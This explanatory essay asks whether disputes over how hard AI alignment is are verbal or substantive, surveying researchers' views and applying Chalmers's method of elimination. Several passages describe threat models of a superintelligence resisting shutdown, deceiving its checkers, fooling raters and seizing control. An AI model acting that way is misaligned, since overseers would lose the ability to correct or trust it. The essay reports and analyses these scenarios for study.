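# Verbal and substantive disagreement about how hard AI alignment is

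## What people disagree about when they say alignment is hard

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Most arguments about how hard this is concern systems far more capable than people. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a superintelligence as an AI that greatly outperforms every human expert at nearly any cognitive task with room for improvement. If such a system pursued something its makers did not intend, it could have reasons to resist shutdown, deceive the people checking it and gather resources, since power is useful for almost any goal. If humans failed to correct enough of this behaviour, AI systems would become the dominant actors on the planet, an outcome Carlsmith calls a loss of control.

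People who take this prospect seriously still differ widely about the odds. Pessimists think alignment will very probably fail on the present course. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Moderates think alignment may well succeed. They include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Seth Herd (2024) put the MIRI leadership's estimate of the probability of doom above 90 percent. Christiano and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, had worked through the same arguments for years and arrived at much lower estimates.

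Pessimists and many moderates alike will say that alignment is hard. The sentence leaves a lot out. A speaker who uses it has in mind some target the AI should meet, some kind of system, some amount of effort, and some number of failures that people could live through. The speaker then judges that success is too unlikely, given all of that. Written out:

Alignment is hard when P(success | target, system, effort, tries) < threshold.

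P is the probability of success given the items after the bar, and the threshold is the lowest probability of success the speaker would accept. The formula has five blanks, and the word "hard" is a sixth. The formula covers only "unlikely to succeed", but people also use "hard" to mean "takes a lot of resources" or "nobody knows how to do it".

Whether alignment counts as hard depends partly on how much effort is assumed and what odds of success are required. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent if there is strong political will to prevent it, and at 75 percent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Someone who accepts these figures and asks only for better-than-even odds will call alignment manageable in the first case and hard in the second, while someone who accepts them but insists on 99 percent will call it hard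 in both. Philosophers call this kind of dispute verbal, because the two people agree on every number and differ only in what they mean by "hard". But people can also mean the same thing by "hard", assume the same effort, and still give different probabilities, and then they disagree about the world.

### Filling in the blanks

The least demanding target people use is avoiding mass death. Soares, crediting Yudkowsky, counts an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) as safe if it has less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Yudkowsky uses the same standard when he calls alignment lethally difficult. A more ambitious target is an AI that follows its operators' instructions and accepts correction from them. The most ambitious is what Carlsmith calls complete alignment, in which an AI fully shares the values people would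 hold after unlimited reflection.

One old argument for requiring complete alignment is that a superintelligence with long-term goals would pursue them without restraint and would not let anyone correct it, so even a small error in the goals would ruin the future. Carlsmith does not take any step of this argument for granted. He thinks people can probably limit what a superintelligence is able to do, give it rules as well as goals, and keep the ability to shut it down. His definition of solving alignment is correspondingly modest. Someone must have built superintelligent agents and become able to draw out their main useful abilities safely, before any loss of control. He does not require that the method work for still more powerful systems, that it keep pace with reckless competitors, or that the safety last. A developer could solve alignment on this definition and lose control to a rival's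 AI a month later. Many pessimists would not call that a solution, but this disagreement would be about the definition.

The system people have in mind can range from present language models, through an AI that could do the work of a human researcher, to a superintelligence. One person can therefore give opposite verdicts on different systems without contradiction. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. His colleague Jan Leike made a similar point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), saying that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman.

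An AI that could do a researcher's work matters because several developers hope to use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. If that plan is sound, humans only have to align this AI, and it will then align the superintelligence. Much of the disagreement about whether alignment is hard is about whether the plan can work.

The target and the system often shift together. The writer plex argued in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (March 2026) that "alignment" originally meant the problem of building minds that would stay beneficial if they became strongly superhuman, and that AI companies now use it for something much easier, roughly getting AIs to do what users ask. By plex's test, an AI is not aligned in the original sense if someone can use it to build a research system that then breaks its guardrails. One commenter objected that governments could watch for dangerous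 projects, as they do with nuclear weapons, and that a less perfect AI would then be good enough. So how demanding the target has to be depends partly on what the rest of society does.

Claims that alignment is hard can differ in what they assume about who does the work, how long they have and how careful they are. Yudkowsky said in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he was not calling any of the difficulties he listed impossible for ordinary human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries, though he is often taken to think that alignment is beyond human ability. He was alarmed by the prospect of having neither that much time nor the chance to retry.

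The same engineering problem can look hopeless or routine depending on how many failures people can survive. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 30 percent with one attempt, about 83 percent with five (1 − 0.7⁵), and about 97 percent with ten. Real attempts are not independent. People learn from failures, which helps, but a flaw that all the attempts share could make every one of them fail. Pessimists hold that we get only one attempt, because the first misaligned AI able to kill everyone would do so. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would suffice, told Transformer that we can fail many times and still be fine. He argued that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, since models are expensive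 to build, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly. This disagreement is about how AI develops, so agreeing on definitions would not resolve it.

The threshold for acceptable safety varies by orders of magnitude. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks safe AI is possible, but he said in December 2025 that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Soares would settle for a 50% chance of success, so a method that works 95 times out of 100 would easily meet his threshold but fall far short of Russell's.

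That leaves the word "hard". Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment*, a page on an explanatory wiki to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, separates levels of difficulty that casual talk runs together:

- Some problems are straightforward, but somebody does have to solve them.
- Others are straightforward for people who see them coming. Early versions of the problem do not force a general solution, so a project without foresight may adopt a fix that later stops working.
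- Some take extra time and money. Making an operating system secure adds well over 5 percent to development time, and a comparable burden on alignment would give careless competitors a head start.
- Some have a simple solution in principle, but leave a worrying chance that the solution contains a hidden mistake.
- Some look solvable, but nobody knows how. They may need new ideas, or many years of thought that cannot be sped up by adding people.
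- Some are unsolvable with any realistic effort, and designers have to find a way around them.

A problem in the third group takes a lot of work, one in the fourth is risky, and one in the fifth has no known method of solution. A problem can easily have one of these features without the others. One that takes a huge amount of work may be nearly certain to be solved once somebody does it, and one that nobody yet knows how to solve may turn out to need little work. The amount of work also matters more in a race. Arbital points out that if dozens or hundreds of groups could build AGI carelessly, and alignment took much more work, open development would be untenable, because some of those groups would skip the safety work and build AGI first.

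### Scales from easy to impossible

Several people have tried to put all of this on a single scale. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are largely enough. Anthropic names reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI supplies much of that feedback by applying written principles. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic adds that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

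In 2023, Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, drew this spectrum as a graph with the labels trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.) The graph is popular because it lets people show their uncertainty as a curve. Hubinger, for instance, puts substantial probability on the Apollo region and doubts that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could be close.

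*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to give the line a unit by converting its labels into person-years, using rough estimates the author got from AI models.

| Problem | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3 to 3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| P versus NP, guessed total | 6,000 to 60,000 |
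| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600 to 27,000 |

The individual figures are rough, and the author admits that the total for P versus NP is close to an arbitrary guess, but the ordering is still revealing. By these estimates, P versus NP takes about as much work as making steam engines safe and about a hundredth of the work of Apollo, yet it sits to the right of both on Olah's graph. The author concludes that the line tracks the amount of work up to Apollo, and beyond that tracks how much a problem needs a new idea that money cannot buy. Two people who mark the same spot on it may therefore mean different things.

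The line also omits how many tries developers get, as an argument between Hubinger and the essayist Michael Dickens shows. Hubinger wrote that if alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, we are in the trivial or steam-engine region, and he does not expect us to fail there. Dickens replied in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (January 2026) that people would probably still die. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which stationary steam pumps had never needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. That mistake was survivable, but Dickens asks readers to imagine designing the vehicle when any error is fatal. He adds that a developer in a hurry might skip even easy safety work. One reader commented that "steam-engine world" means a world where nobody has to succeed first time, in which case Dickens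 was describing a different world. Another comment treated the axis as roughly a count of person-hours, which does not specify the number of tries. Dickens's objection applies to anyone who infers little danger from little work, but whether Hubinger did so depends on which reading of the graph he had in mind.

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) defines each level by technique rather than by analogy. A level is the method that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the world.

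| Level | What is enough | What the AI is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without reckless goals | It does the commonsense version of what people ask |
| 2 | RLHF | It needs careful human feedback on unusual cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | It needs richer feedback than humans alone can supply |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they could not judge unaided | It learns to fool ordinary human raters |
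| 5 | The same, with AIs doing research to improve the oversight | It still fools weaker forms of oversight |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the AI's internal workings | It deceives even under perfect feedback on its behaviour |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems to learn how misalignment arises | It defeats oversight, but people can still contain it |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | It becomes dangerous too fast for experiments |
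| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the method behind present AI | No change to deep learning makes it safe |
| 10 | Nothing | Aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle |

Martin guesses that the biggest jumps lie between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. The scale makes it clearer what a speaker expects to happen, since "RLHF will be enough" is a much more definite claim than "it's a steam engine". It covers only the technical problem, so a world at level 2 could still go badly if companies deliberately trained their systems on crude goals.

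Martin gives two readings of what it means for a technique to be enough. It might have to keep working however intelligent the system becomes, or it might only have to work on a system capable enough to lower the overall risk, for example by improving computer security or doing alignment research. On the second reading, difficulty again depends on which system people have in mind. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), makes this explicit by breaking difficulty into the AI's architecture, the tasks it must perform to reduce the risk, and the complexity of the feedback it needs to perform them as intended. Stephen McAleese had suggested plotting task difficulty and feedback on separate axes. The follow-up doesn't do this, because views on the two tend to be correlated. People who think the AI will need elaborate oversight also tend to think it must do something drastic, such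 as building self-replicating nanotechnology, while others expect simpler feedback and easier tasks.

The correlation seems real, but it is a poor reason to merge the axes. A pessimist at level 8 and a moderate at level 3 might be picturing different tasks, and might agree about how to align an AI for either one. We can't tell from a single number whether they disagree about alignment or are just picturing different tasks.

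### Ordinary difficulty, little effort

Soares is a pessimist, but in 2022 he wrote that it is "flatly false" that his gloom comes from considering alignment extraordinarily difficult on a technical level, as many people think. He sees it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field. It may be somewhat trickier than physics, because intelligence is complicated, or somewhat easier, because people can look inward at a working mind. But he thinks the mastery has to come early, before people have much experience with general intelligences. He despaired because he saw almost nobody working on the hard parts and did not expect that to change in time.

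He thinks the hard parts of alignment arise because an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment. His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and this left humans with appetites for food and sex. When humans became able to reason about genetic fitness, they kept these appetites rather than adopting fitness as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

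Soares then imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many simulated environments. It teaches the AI to pursue objectives described in English and to let certain characters shut it down, and finds that it answers moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Later the system becomes general enough to master subjects far outside its training, such as bioengineering. Soares calls this the sharp left turn. The system's reasoning skill carries over, because every training environment rewarded the same ways of thinking accurately. But many different goals are compatible with good reasoning, and nothing pulls the system towards the one its makers wanted. An agent with almost any goal also does better by staying switched on, so the system's new competence undermines its trained willingness to be shut down.

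Soares says the usual reply is that a government or large company would have a slightly weaker AI first, so no single system could take over the world. He answers that humans broke sharply from the other animals once they appeared. His critics respond that natural selection was not optimising very intelligently, or that human success came from culture, which nothing could now repeat. Soares does not pursue the exchange further, but he concedes that, inconveniently, most of the early evidence he would expect to see is already in, so a run of well-behaved models before the turn would do little to change his mind. That does not refute him, but it means his case depends heavily on one historical example, and a moderate can fairly ask for more evidence.

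Soares's view of the odds is separable from his view of the technical problem. Leike titled a January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* and added that it "increasingly looks solvable". Soares could agree that alignment is solvable and remain just as pessimistic. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) makes Soares's complaint in its title, but it predicts that alignment will come the way most progress in deep learning has, through experiments, hacks and intuition. Soares disagrees with it on this point, since experiments on earlier systems will mislead people if the sharp left turn is real.

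### Which differences the definitions explain

Herd searched discussion threads for the reasons careful people still disagree, and listed cruxes, the claims that the wider disagreement depends on. Two of them concern the meanings of words. The first is "alignment". Some pessimistic arguments assume that developers must identify and specify the values of all humanity, whereas Herd expects them to build AIs that follow instructions, and thinks Christiano's relative optimism is based on a similar target. The second is "AGI". People who call near-term AI tools low-risk and people who call autonomous superintelligence very dangerous may both be right, and Herd agrees with both.

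The first item on Herd's list, and in Herd's view the most underrated, is whether to count human weakness. An optimist may imagine a good team working carefully, while MIRI's leaders imagine rivalry, missed messages and cut corners. They have said in effect that people could botch alignment even if it were fairly easy. This is the effort blank again, but filling it in takes a judgement about how institutions behave, not just a definition. The remaining items, which are about AI itself, include whether good behaviour in language models will carry over to very different systems and how closely an AI's values must match ours. Herd later added the question of whether a superintelligence that cares about future outcomes must resist correction. The researcher Steve Byrnes argues that it could have other goals as well. Herd agrees but worries that the mixture might not stay stable as the system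 learns and modifies itself.

An exchange in the comments under Herd's post is a small test of how much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Herd claimed that aiming for instruction-following simplifies the problem massively. A commenter answered that it helps only a little, because choosing a goal was never the hardest part. The commenter quoted a 2004 paper by Yudkowsky that ranked choosing something nice for the AI to do below designing a framework that does not wipe out humanity. Herd replied that instruction-following helps with the harder part too, because if the AI gets smarter slowly, people can stop, question and correct it at each stage and use its help in aligning the next. The commenter doubted that those stages would exist, because an AI able to help in that way would already be as creative as humanity, and the process that made it so would probably be fast and still running.

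## How philosophers tell a verbal dispute from a substantive one

Some arguments depend entirely on definitions. The American philosopher William James described one in *Pragmatism* (1907). A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks quickly round the tree, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People disagreed about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on what "going round" means. If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he does not, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. James thought that people who drew this distinction would have nothing left to argue about.

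David Chalmers built a general theory on cases like this one in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He thinks many philosophical disputes are at least partly verbal. Clearing away the verbal part can end such a dispute or leave a smaller, clearer one worth having.

### What makes a dispute verbal

The squirrel dispute is clearly verbal, but it is hard to say why. A common proposal is that the two sides define a word differently and would agree about everything if each replaced the word with its own definition. Chalmers accepts this as a useful rule of thumb, but many words have no clear definition. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish, though he grants that it has lungs and warm blood and that other fish do not. He and the naturalist Linnaeus could agree on every fact of whale anatomy even if neither could define "fish" exactly.

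Another common proposal uses propositions, the true-or-false claims that sentences express. Suppose the disputed sentence expresses one proposition, p, for the person who asserts it and another, q, for the person who denies it. The dispute is verbal if both people agree that p is true and q is false. In the squirrel case, p would be that the man passes north, east, south and west of the squirrel, and q would be that he passes its front, right, back and left.

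Chalmers finds this too narrow, because people often intend their words to mean whatever their community means by them. If everyone arguing about the squirrel uses "go round" in this way, and the phrase has only one meaning in English, then the two sides disagree about the same proposition and one of them is wrong. But a good dictionary would settle the argument, which is as pointless as before.

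Daniel Cohnitz's *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (2020) borrows a clearer example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on Earth. Guido, a native German speaker, replies that there are far fewer, because he thinks the English word "billion" means the same as the German "Billion", a million million. Both intend to speak ordinary English, so Guido has denied exactly what Fozzy asserted, even though they have the same beliefs about the world's population. Someone new to AI safety could easily make the same mistake with "alignment", by intending to use the word as researchers do while misunderstanding how they use it.

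Chalmers therefore proposes a broader definition. A dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means, and the dispute arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. "In virtue of" means that the disagreement about meaning explains the dispute rather than merely causing it. If two people quarrel over a word, come to dislike each other, and then start contradicting each other about taxes, the quarrel caused the tax dispute but doesn't make it verbal.

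As a rough test, a dispute is verbal if reasonable parties would agree about the sentence once they agreed on the meaning of the word. Chalmers offers this only as an approximation, because settling the meaning might also make people more cooperative and lead them to agree about other things. He also suggests asking what depends on the answer. Usually nothing depends on whether the man went round the squirrel. But a dispute can be pointless without being verbal. If two people disagreed about whether the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi contain an even number of odd digits, one of them would be wrong about a mathematical fact, even if nothing depended on it.

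Many disputes are only partly verbal, which Chalmers defines as arising partly from a disagreement about a word and partly from a disagreement about something else. A person who says that alignment is hard may have a more demanding target in mind than a person who denies it, and may also expect developers to do worse at any given target. If the two agreed on the target, they would disagree less, but they would still disagree about how well developers would do at meeting it.

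Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. Two people who agree about how the man and the animal moved can have a verbal dispute over "The man goes round the squirrel". Two others could have a substantive dispute over the same sentence if they agree that he went round something but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. Chalmers concludes that no question is verbal apart from the people asking it. So it makes little sense to ask whether the dispute over alignment's difficulty is verbal in general. We can only ask whether it is verbal between particular people, and the answer depends on what else they agree about.

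### Taking the word away

In practice, people often cannot say what they mean by a word, and it can be unclear whether two speakers mean the same thing. Chalmers recommends a method that does not require them to. He calls it the method of elimination:

1. Bar the disputed word, together with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about. This disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the original dispute.
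3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was wholly verbal, unless the language has run out of words for stating it.

If two people disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer, and also about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, their dispute is substantive because they can continue it without the word "murderer". People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find it much harder to continue without the word "planet", since they probably agree about Pluto's size and orbit.

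The second step requires that the new disagreement be part of the old one. For Chalmers, this means that if the parties came to agree that the new sentence is true, they would agree that the original is true, and if they came to agree that the new one is false, they would agree that the original is false. He adds that agreement on the new sentence must not settle the original just by settling what the disputed word means. Two astronomers might stop arguing about whether Pluto is a planet once they agreed that scientists should use astronomical terms in whatever way is most useful to science, but only because this would tell them how to use "planet".

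If the replacement sentence causes the same trouble as the original, the parties can apply the method again and bar the new word too. Chalmers illustrates this with free will. One philosopher says that people could have free will even if earlier events determined everything they did, and another denies it. Without the words "free will", they may still disagree about whether such people would be morally responsible for their actions, which would make their dispute substantive. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson differ in this way. J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom, on the other hand, may largely agree about moral responsibility and differ only over whether that much of it deserves the name "free will", in which case their dispute over the same sentence is verbal.

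For disputes about what something is, Chalmers has a shortcut he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says freedom is the ability to do what you want, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of your choices. They drop the word "freedom", call the two abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂, and ask whether they disagree about either. If they disagree, for example, about which one moral responsibility requires, they have a substantive disagreement. If they agree about everything each ability involves and how valuable it is, they were only arguing about which one to call "freedom".

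People can do the same with "alignment". Let alignment₁ mean following instructions and accepting correction, and alignment₂ mean Carlsmith's complete alignment. They can then ask whether present methods could achieve either one, and whether alignment₁ would be enough to keep a superintelligence from causing a catastrophe. A pessimist and a moderate may well disagree about that, whatever they call the two targets.

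Someone might accept all the facts about two things called "alignment" and still ask which one is really alignment. Chalmers thinks little of interest remains in that question. Studying a community can show how it uses the word, but he says that caring about the question beyond that would be a kind of fetish. He advises people to ask what they want X to do, rather than what X is, and then look for something that can do it. For alignment, that could mean asking which properties an AI would need before people could safely let it do research without close supervision.

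Eliezer Yudkowsky described a very similar method three years earlier, in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). It builds on a story from his *Disputing Definitions*, in which Albert and Barry argue about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound, even though they agree about everything that happens in the forest. If neither may say "sound", Albert has to say that the tree produces acoustic vibrations and Barry that nobody has an auditory experience, and each can accept what the other says. Yudkowsky is stricter than Chalmers in that he warns people not to invent a new word for the banned one, and tells them to describe what they would observe and the mechanisms behind it. The subscript gambit introduces new words, but it gives each an explicit meaning first.

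Yudkowsky also used the method to find hidden disagreement. In *Taboo Your Words*, he guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether we will have artificial intelligence in thirty years. But if they had to describe what they expect to see without using that term, or words like "computers" and "think", their expectations might conflict. Chalmers calls such apparent agreement "verbal agreement". It is easy to overlook, since people who seem to agree have little reason to check what they mean.

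### When there are no more words to take away

The third step makes an exception for what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only predicate is "tall", its speakers can have a substantive dispute about whether someone is tall, but they can't state any dispute once they bar the word. English has a much larger vocabulary, but the same thing can happen with its most basic words.

Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, disagree about whether some lie was right. They stop using the word "right" and find that they still disagree about whether people ought to tell such lies. But "ought" is close to a synonym, so they stop using it too. Once they have given up all moral words, they may agree about everything they can still say, including who lied, why, and what happened next. Chalmers thinks they may still have a bedrock dispute,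 which is a substantive dispute that nobody can restate in more basic terms. His other main examples are whether mice are conscious and whether anything exists besides the smallest particles.

Chalmers says that people can only rarely call a dispute bedrock. If they could do so whenever they ran out of arguments, the method would be useless. Two people who agree about an object's wheels, engine and use, but disagree about whether it is a car, are arguing about the word. He suggests that bedrock concepts may include consciousness, some kinds of "ought", existence, location and time. But he has no foolproof way to identify them, and philosophers disagree about particular cases. For example, Chalmers thinks that a further question about consciousness remains once we know everything that a mind does, while Daniel Dennett held that none does.

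"Hard" is much more like "car" than like "conscious". If two people agree about what it would take to align some AI, how likely each kind of effort is to succeed, and what would happen if it failed, it is difficult to see what is left for them to dispute about whether alignment is hard. The wider argument could still reach bedrock over whether to go ahead with a project. Two people might agree that the project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and agree about all its benefits, but disagree about whether anyone ought to go ahead. If they couldn't use "ought", "acceptable" and similar words, they might have nothing left to say, but this would not show that their disagreement was verbal.

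### An invented pair

In an invented example, Ana and Ben both think that developers will either make a careful, well-funded effort to align advanced AI or rush it in a race with their competitors. They both put the chance of success at 0.9 with careful effort and 0.2 in a race. Ana says that alignment is hard, meaning that it would probably fail in a race, while Ben says that it is not hard, meaning that careful people would probably succeed.

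If Ana and Ben apply the method of elimination, they restate their views without the words "hard", "easy" and "difficult". Ana says that alignment has a 20 percent chance of success in a race, and Ben agrees. Ben says that it has a 90 percent chance with careful effort, and Ana agrees. Unless they can find something else to disagree about, their dispute was wholly verbal, because they had only assumed different amounts of effort when they used the word "hard".

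Now suppose someone asks how likely they think success is overall. To answer, they need a further number, the chance that developers will make a careful effort. If that chance is c, then

P(success) = 0.9c + 0.2(1 − c).

Ana expects a race and puts c at 0.1, which gives 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27. Ben expects governments and companies to slow down and puts c at 0.7, which gives 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. They now have an important disagreement about politics. Anything Ana taught Ben about machine learning would close the gap only if it also changed his view of how companies will behave.

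Whether this political disagreement was part of their dispute about "hard" depends on why Ben was thinking about careful effort. Perhaps he was describing the future he expects, and would call alignment hard if he came to expect a race. If Ana would likewise stop calling it hard once she expected a careful effort, the political disagreement was part of the dispute, so the dispute was only partly verbal. But perhaps Ben was talking about what careful people could achieve, whether or not anyone is careful. Then he would still say "not hard" even if he expected a race, and the dispute over the word was wholly verbal, though he and Ana also had a substantive dispute about politics. In either case, they now know that they should be talking about politics. Chalmers allows for both possibilities and thinks the difference matters little in practice.

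They could also have disagreed about the 0.2. Suppose Ben thinks a race is as likely as Ana does, but that even rushed developers would succeed two times in three. His overall forecast would still be 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69.

| | Success with careful effort | Success in a race | Chance of careful effort | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Ben, if they differ about politics | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.69 |
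| Ben, if they differ about technique | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

In the last row, Ana and Ben still disagree after they bar "hard". Their remaining disagreement is technical and concerns how well alignment methods work when people are in a hurry. Experiments might help settle it, but Ana and Ben should first apply the method to "race" too. If she is imagining developers who have two weeks for safety work and he is imagining two years, the technical disagreement may also turn out to be verbal.

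A reader who saw only the overall forecasts in the table, 0.27 for Ana and 0.69 for Ben, could not tell whether they disagree about governments or about AI. People can also give the same verdict and still disagree. Suppose a third person, Cal, says, like Ana, that alignment is hard, but thinks that even a careful effort would succeed only one time in ten. Ana and Cal would seem to agree, but Ana shares Ben's view of what a careful effort can do.

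### Does a dispute have to fool the people in it?

Chalmers's definition assumes that people have beliefs, at least tacit ones, about what their words mean. Cohnitz objects that young children use many words correctly before they have the concepts such beliefs require. He also points out that Guido presumably believes that "seven billion" means seven billion. If the content of a belief depends on the wider community, as a word's meaning does, it is hard to say what Guido's false belief is. Cohnitz prefers to look at how each speaker is disposed to apply the word to possible cases.

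Chalmers partly anticipates this objection. He mentions a rough check, which is to ask whether the parties would still disagree if they meant the same thing, and notes that it does not require every speaker to have beliefs about meaning. Cohnitz thinks this version is closer to the truth. His focus on cases is also useful in practice, because people who cannot define "aligned" can usually say whether they would apply the word to an AI that obeys its operators but would help one of them seize power.

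Carrie Jenkins's *Merely Verbal Disputes* (2013) proposed a rival account, on which two people are having a merely verbal dispute if they sincerely engage in what looks like a dispute, do not disagree about its subject matter, and only appear to disagree because they use some part of the language differently. Cohnitz explains that Jenkins requires sincerity because people can contradict each other without disagreeing about anything, as when two actors argue on stage or someone plays devil's advocate. The rough check would wrongly count these exchanges as verbal disputes, since the two people already agree about the sentence and would still agree after settling its meaning.

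Cohnitz replies that sincerity is not enough. On one account, the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine both thought that we should find out what exists from our best scientific theories. Quine was willing to call this "ontology", but Carnap was not. If both knew that they agreed, only their readers thought they were having a dispute. Cohnitz therefore requires at least one party to believe that they disagree. In *Merely Verbal Disputes and Common Ground* (2023), James Miller revises Jenkins's framework using the idea of common ground, which is roughly what the people in a conversation take for granted together. He argues that this explains devil's advocates better.

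All of these accounts would make Ana and Ben's original dispute verbal. But Jenkins's definition depends heavily on the subject matter, which is often unclear in arguments about AI. Ana and Ben agree if they are discussing what a given amount of effort would achieve, but not if they are discussing whether humanity will survive and put c at 0.1 and 0.7. Cohnitz follows Balcerak Jackson in assuming that there is always some question that both parties are trying to answer. It helps to find out what that question was before judging whether a real exchange is verbal. It is also risky to compare two public statements about AI and report a clash, because the people who made them may know that they agree, as in the case of Carnap and Quine.

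### Words worth fighting over

People can care a great deal about a word even when they agree about all the facts it describes. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), discuss an argument that the philosopher Peter Ludlow heard on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. The callers knew how fast he was and what he had won, but only some of them used "athlete" for animals as well as people. Plunkett and Sundell think both sides said something true, given what they meant. But each side was also pressing the other to use the word its way, and they could not both succeed. Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how people ought to use a word, conducted by using the word rather than discussing it.

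Such disputes can be worth having, because the choice of words affects what people do. In another of Plunkett and Sundell's examples, two cooks taste the same chili, and one calls it spicy while the other says it is not spicy at all. They may agree about how it tastes, but once everyone in the kitchen calls it spicy, nobody will add more chilies. The stakes are higher when people argue about whether waterboarding is torture. One side may follow the United Nations definition, which covers any severe suffering inflicted to punish someone or to get information. The other may follow an old US Justice Department definition, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or lasting damage to the body. Distinguishing torture₁ from torture₂ would not end that argument, because the two sides would still disagree about how prisoners should be treated.

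In a later paper, *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), Plunkett and Sundell distinguish negotiations of this kind from disputes about how people actually use a word. Guido is wrong about how people use "billion", and he would presumably concede once someone showed him a dictionary. The radio callers would not, because each could reply that the dictionary ought to change.

Chalmers makes much the same point, so this does not refute him. He calls a dispute *merely* verbal only when nothing important depends on the word, and he gives several cases where something does. A court has to settle what counts as murder or marriage, and people who have signed a contract need to know what its terms cover. In a Monty Python sketch, a customer who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. What counts as an argument matters to him because he wants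 what he paid for. Chalmers also uses the philosopher C. S. Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for questions about what words ought to mean, and he thinks the dispute about Pluto is best understood as one about such a question.

The method of elimination can still mislead a careless user here. Chalmers tells the parties to state their disagreement without using or mentioning the word, but people who disagree about how to use a word have to mention it to say so. If no disagreement remains after the method is applied, it is worth also asking whether anything depends on whose use of the word is adopted.

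The choice of word may matter to Ana and Ben. Ana may fear that politicians who hear that alignment is "not hard" will do nothing to slow the race. Ben may fear that if everyone calls it "hard", good researchers will think it hopeless and work on something else. They could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which word will do more harm. That disagreement is substantive, but it is about how audiences react, not about AI. Plunkett and Sundell note that people in such disputes can have different motives and address different audiences. Both matter in arguments about AI risk, since many are public and the participants often hope to persuade readers more than each other.

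A legal definition would raise the stakes further. Suppose a law forbade companies to release a model until they had shown it to be aligned. Lawyers could not simply drop the word "aligned", so someone would have to choose a definition. People would have good reason to fight over the choice, because a company might be free to sell a model under one definition and not under another. But the choice would only affect which models companies could release, and would not make any particular model safer.

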